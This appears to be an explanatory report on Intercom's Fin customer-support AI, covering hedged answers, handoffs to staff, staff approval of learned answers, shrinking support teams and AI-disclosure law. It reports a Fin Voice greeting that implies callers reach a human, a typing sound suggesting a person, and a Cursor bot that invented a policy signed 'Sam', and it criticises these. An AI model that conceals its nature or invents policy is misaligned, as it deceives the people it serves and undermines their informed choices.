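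An AI reviewer could read far more transcripts, and the company offers AI-scored reviews of conversations, but these scores need checking too. *FECT* (2025), which examines AI-generated claims about contact centre conversations, points out that most such conversations contain no explicit evidence for or against a claim. In one example, an AI system claims that a customer chose a dental plan to see a specific dentist. The customer never says so outright, so a reviewer has to infer it from a request to change plans and a separate remark about a dentist. An AI reviewer often has to make the same kind of inference when it decides whether Fin solved a problem. A business would need people to check a random sample of its verdicts, and that sample would have to be just as large to support the same confidence.

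## Admitting doubt, handing over to people and earning trust

Few businesses will check 3,000 replies by hand, so it helps if Fin tells customers when an answer is uncertain. Traynor told Asplund in 2023 that he wanted Fin to respond in one of three ways. When it is confident, it should give a straight answer. When it has a likely answer but isn't sure, it should offer its best guess, name the article it relied on and ask the customer what they think. When it doesn't know, it should say so and pass the conversation to a person.

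In the Tessl interview the following year, he illustrated this with a shop's opening hours. If a customer asks whether the shop is open at 10 on Monday morning, Fin says yes. If the customer asks about 3 p.m. on Christmas Day, Fin says it doesn't know, explains what it has read and what that suggests, and advises the customer to check. Traynor said he would want a human to do the same.

The Christmas question is a good test because an article that gives the hours as "every day, 9 to 6" seems to answer it. A model that takes the sentence literally will tell customers the business is open on Christmas when it is closed.

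### What a hedge is worth

When an AI agent hedges, the customer has to check the answer. That works for a question about opening hours, since the customer can ring the shop on Christmas Eve. But a customer who asks whether a transfer will arrive before their rent is due may have no other way to find out.

Hedging also has to target the answers most likely to be wrong. Suppose Fin gives 1,000 answers and 20 are wrong. If it hedges 100 of them, including 15 of the wrong ones, hedged answers are wrong 15% of the time and unhedged ones about 0.6%, so the warning is worth heeding. If it hedges 100 at random, both kinds are wrong about 2% of the time and the warning is useless. Traynor gave no figures like these for Fin. Fin will probably fail to hedge the misreadings that Reid described at launch, because the model has found a passage that appears to settle the question.

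Elsewhere in the 2023 interview, Traynor suggested an alternative for unsure answers, in which Fin drafts a reply and hands it to a support worker. Intercom's own support team already worked this way. The customer waits longer, but the support worker may know the answer. A hedged answer is probably enough for a question about a shop's holiday hours, while a bank might prefer to have a person check a draft. Intercom meant to give businesses some choice about how much risk to take, and its launch post included a prototype of a setting for Fin's "level of creativity".

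### How a business controls the handoff

Connolly explained the third response in the Intercom webinar. Fin would admit that it didn't know or couldn't discuss the subject, and offer to pass the customer to the support team. It could ask clarifying questions first to give the worker who took over some context.

A business may want a person to take over even when Fin knows the answer. In the launch podcast, Traynor suggested sending free users straight to the bot, and a VIP customer straight to a support worker if one was idle. For sensitive questions, he told Asplund, a business could bypass the LLM and have Resolution Bot send an answer that a person had written. The business then controls the wording, although Resolution Bot could still match the answer to the wrong question. Reid thought some businesses would want a person to approve refunds, and said there would always have to be "a human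 approval path".

Traynor's most urgent example was a customer of Revolut, an online bank, who writes that they have been hacked and are losing their money. He told Podjarny that future support teams would probably still keep an "escape switch" for such messages, because nobody in that position wants a reply from a "chirpy bot".

The current rules for Fin Voice, which answers phone calls, show how such a switch can work. According to Intercom's *Fin Voice FAQs*, a business can write guidance on when to escalate, and Fin then transfers the caller as soon as the conditions are met. Without guidance, Fin may transfer the caller at once or ask a clarifying question first, and Intercom acknowledges that this varies. If the caller insists on a person, Fin transfers the call. A bank shouldn't rely on the default, because a clarifying question that does no harm when someone wants an invoice delays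 help when a thief is emptying an account.

In *Deploy Fin Voice*, Sher also describes fixed escalation rules based on customer data and other details of the call. A rule always applies when its conditions are met, but one condition may be a label that Fin gave the call. If Fin labels a hacked account as a login problem, a rule for fraud won't apply.

The handoff also needs someone available to take it. When Fin can't resolve a call, the business can have it ring a team, forward the call, offer a callback, explain that nobody is available, or say goodbye and hang up. The bank in Traynor's example would need people to staff a phone line all night.

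### Answering for the first and last time

A handoff can also improve Fin. Traynor has repeatedly said since 2023 that support staff should answer each question for the first and last time. If a question reaches a person, Fin couldn't answer it, but once that person has replied, Fin should be able to answer it next time.

Businesses had asked for something similar with Resolution Bot. They wanted a worker to be able to answer a customer and then add that answer straight to the bot. Reid said in Intercom's launch podcast that this had never worked because turning one reply into a reusable answer took too much effort. He thought LLMs could make this simple enough that a worker would only have to approve the answer after finishing a conversation.

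To protect privacy, Reid insisted on an approval step between private conversations and lasting support knowledge. In his example, he asks the bot for Traynor's credit card number, which the bot has from another conversation Traynor was in. He called this unacceptable.

Approval can also stop Fin from treating a one-off favour as policy. Suppose a worker refunds one customer after a week of outages, although the rules don't require it. If that reply goes into Fin's knowledge unedited, Fin may promise the same refund to everyone with a similar complaint. The person who approves the reply has to decide whether it states a rule or an exception, and how long it will stay true. Traynor's example in the Complex Systems interview was a Black Friday coupon. A worker tells one customer that it has expired, confirms the answer in Fin and never sees the question again. But that answer may be wrong by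 the following November.

In 2024, Traynor wanted Fin eventually to run more of this loop itself by asking staff a question in Slack, the workplace chat tool, relaying their answer to the customer and possibly updating the knowledge base. That would make the approval step more important, because a colleague typing a quick reply is thinking about one customer and may not realise the reply could become policy.

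The loop does little about Traynor's "dark matter", because it starts only when Fin hands over a question.

### From "AI plus humans" to AI by default

In 2023, Traynor described the future of support to Asplund as "AI plus humans", with people handling complicated problems and those "of high emotion and high urgency". Eoghan McCabe, the company's chief executive, said in the same interview that AI would not replace humans, and he expected big teams of support staff to teach the bots. He also thought instant answers would encourage customers to ask more questions, so a business might need about as many staff as before.

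Traynor's forecast soon became less reassuring for support staff. In 2024, he told Podjarny that future teams could quite possibly be about 10% of their current size. By late 2025, when he spoke to McKenzie, he was advising businesses to use Fin by default and hand over to people when needed. He acknowledged that support teams with AI agents were smaller, though he saw better-paid careers for the people who ran the automation. He had also dropped his advice that start-ups should wait to use Fin until they really knew their customers.

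He criticised businesses that gave free users instant answers from Fin but made premium customers wait 37 minutes for a person. At launch he had suggested sending a VIP straight to a support worker, but only if one was sitting idle, so in both cases he was trying to spare the customer a wait. The main change was that he had come to trust Fin more with valuable customers.

Fin also gained the ability to carry out tasks. *Intercom Expands Fin Agent with Multimodal AI* (The Letter Two, March 2025) described Fin Tasks, which lets a business explain a job in ordinary language and have Fin do it within the business's rules. By the end of that year, Traynor listed orders, refunds, name changes and account updates among the things AI did in support. Fin Voice can now process a refund during a call without transferring the caller.

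Human approval has therefore partly moved from individual refunds to the procedure that Fin follows, although Traynor noted that some regulated industries may still need a named person to approve each refund. With this change, a wrongly refused refund is more likely to stay hidden than a wrongly paid one. A payment appears in the accounts, where somebody can find it, but a refusal moves no money, so the business depends on the customer to object.

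The remaining staff get harder work. Traynor told Podjarny that a support team's average handling time goes up after a business adopts Fin, because the easy questions no longer reach it. McKenzie, a former support worker, said that the hardest problems sometimes come from the most difficult people. A business that cuts too many support staff also loses the people whose answers Fin is supposed to learn from.

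### "Human please"

In 2023, customers would write "Human please" when they saw a bot icon, which frustrated Traynor because Fin was often about to solve their problem. In the Complex Systems interview, he credited ChatGPT, Claude and even Grok with changing this. He said people had learned from those products that AI could be useful, so they now gave Fin the details it needed and got better answers.

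He gave no figures for the change. Fin also improved a lot over the same period, so customers may have come to trust it partly because it worked better.

Some customers still had doubts two years after the launch. Ruth O'Brien, who leads a support team at Intercom, described in the company's *Trust issues* (2025) conversations in which customers did not believe Fin even though it was right. They asked for a person, who repeated Fin's answer, and this resolved nearly all of these cases. She blamed years of bad chatbots, and suggested that long or badly structured replies might also obscure a correct answer. She advised support staff to confirm Fin's answer in specific terms, for instance by telling the customer that they recommend exactly the same steps.

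By Traynor's argument, customers can't tell a correct answer from a wrong one, so asking a person is one of the few checks they have. When customers doubt Fin and ask a person, they waste a worker's time if Fin is right, which is the case O'Brien was writing about, but they expose the error if Fin is wrong. If customers become more trusting, Fin should resolve more conversations, but the business will also hear about fewer of its mistakes. Staff therefore need to check Fin's answer before vouching for it, because the customer probably won't ask again afterwards.

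People may prefer to talk to a machine about some subjects. Traynor told McKenzie about a payday loan company whose customers were more willing to admit they might miss a payment because they knew they were talking to an AI agent rather than a person who might judge them.

### Whether Fin tells people it is a machine

At launch, Intercom wrote that Fin's replies were "clearly labeled as 'AI'" to help users understand the technology's limitations. The label gives customers a reason to double-check a surprising answer.

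Traynor described a different approach to phone calls in his interview with McKenzie. "We don't even bother saying we're an agent or not", he said of Fin Voice. "We don't say it's a human, but we imply that." The greeting asked callers to describe their whole problem so that they could get where they needed to go. Complex Systems published the interview on 15 January 2026, but it was recorded in about December 2025, since Traynor mentioned that Amazon's re:Invent conference had taken place a couple of weeks before.

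His reason was that callers who knew they had reached an AI just repeated "human", which gave Fin no information about the problem. Callers who got the new greeting described the error on their screen, and Fin could often help. Traynor said you could almost hear them wondering how it had been done.

The objection is that this wins their cooperation by withholding something they care about, which is whether they are talking to a bot. The callers who said "human" had shown that they would choose differently if they knew. A correct answer doesn't fully meet the objection, because people also use that knowledge to decide how much to believe and what to reveal. The loan company's customers spoke freely because they knew no person was listening. Cursor's users received a false policy signed "Sam" and had little reason to suspect that a bot had invented it.

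Intercom's own testing also weakens the practical argument. Its *What is AI Agent disclosure* reports that adding an introduction identifying Fin as an AI agent did not significantly change the resolution rate, and that customer satisfaction scores rose. The page gives no numbers, and it covers chat and email, so callers might react differently. But a phone greeting can identify the AI and still encourage people to explain their problem. One of Sher's sample greetings introduces Fin as "an AI support Agent" that can answer questions or transfer the caller.

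Sher now advises businesses to always make clear that the caller is speaking with an automated assistant, which is the opposite of what Traynor described. The guide departs from this advice in its sample greeting for when the office is closed, which doesn't mention AI. A business can also play callers a typing sound while Fin looks something up. The stated purpose is to show that Fin is working, but the sound also suggests a person at a keyboard.

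### What the law requires

In the EU, Article 50 of the AI Act has required disclosure since 2 August 2026, more than seven months after Traynor's interview. The design agency Ergomania notes that the EU postponed many of the Act's other deadlines but not this one. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, an AI system that deals directly with people must be designed to tell them they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person. A business would struggle to rely on that exception if its greeting implied that the customer was talking to a human.

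Pinsent Masons' *EU AI Act transparency guidelines issued* explains that this general duty falls on providers. The provider is normally the company that develops the system and puts it on the market, in this case Fin's maker. Deployers, the businesses that use the system, have separate duties, including some on deepfakes, according to A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*. Yet Intercom's *AI Agent Disclosure* says deployers must inform people, and the company's terms make its customers responsible for doing so. Such terms can divide the work and costs between the two businesses, but they don't remove the provider's duty under the Act.

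American rules differ by state. California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot online to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a purchase or influence their vote. The law therefore matters more when Fin helps sell something, as it did for a furniture store Traynor described to McKenzie, than when it answers a support question. Utah requires a business to disclose its AI when a customer clearly asks. Maine's broader 2025 law bars a business from using a chatbot in a way that could lead a reasonable consumer to think it is human, unless the business clearly tells them it is not. The greeting Traynor described would be hard to defend under that rule.

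Fin's current settings make disclosure likely in chat and email but do not guarantee it. Intercom made the "AI Agent" label on chat messages optional in July 2025, as it announced in *Let your customers know they’re speaking with an AI Agent* (2025). The label stayed on for businesses that already used Fin and is off by default for newer ones. The default chat greeting now tells customers that they are speaking with an AI agent and can ask for the team at any time, but the business can rewrite it. Businesses have to add their own notice on channels such as WhatsApp and SMS. Emails identify the AI agent in a footer, which the business can switch off.

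The company recommends keeping at least one of the label and the introduction, and says it is not responsible if a business removes both. Article 50 concerns how the provider designs the system, so European regulators could still ask the company why its design lets a business remove every notice.
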